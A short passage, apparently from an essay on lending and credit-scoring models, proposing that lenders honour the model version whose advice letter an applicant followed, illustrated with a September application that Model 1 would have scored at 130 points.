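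None of this helps someone who has already acted on a letter. The lender could promise that anyone who follows its letter's advice within a year will get a decision from the model version that produced the advice. If Model 2 were more accurate, the lender would make some loans it would rather refuse, but only to people who had followed their letters. Under such a promise, Model 1 would have scored the September application at 130 points and the applicant would have received the loan.
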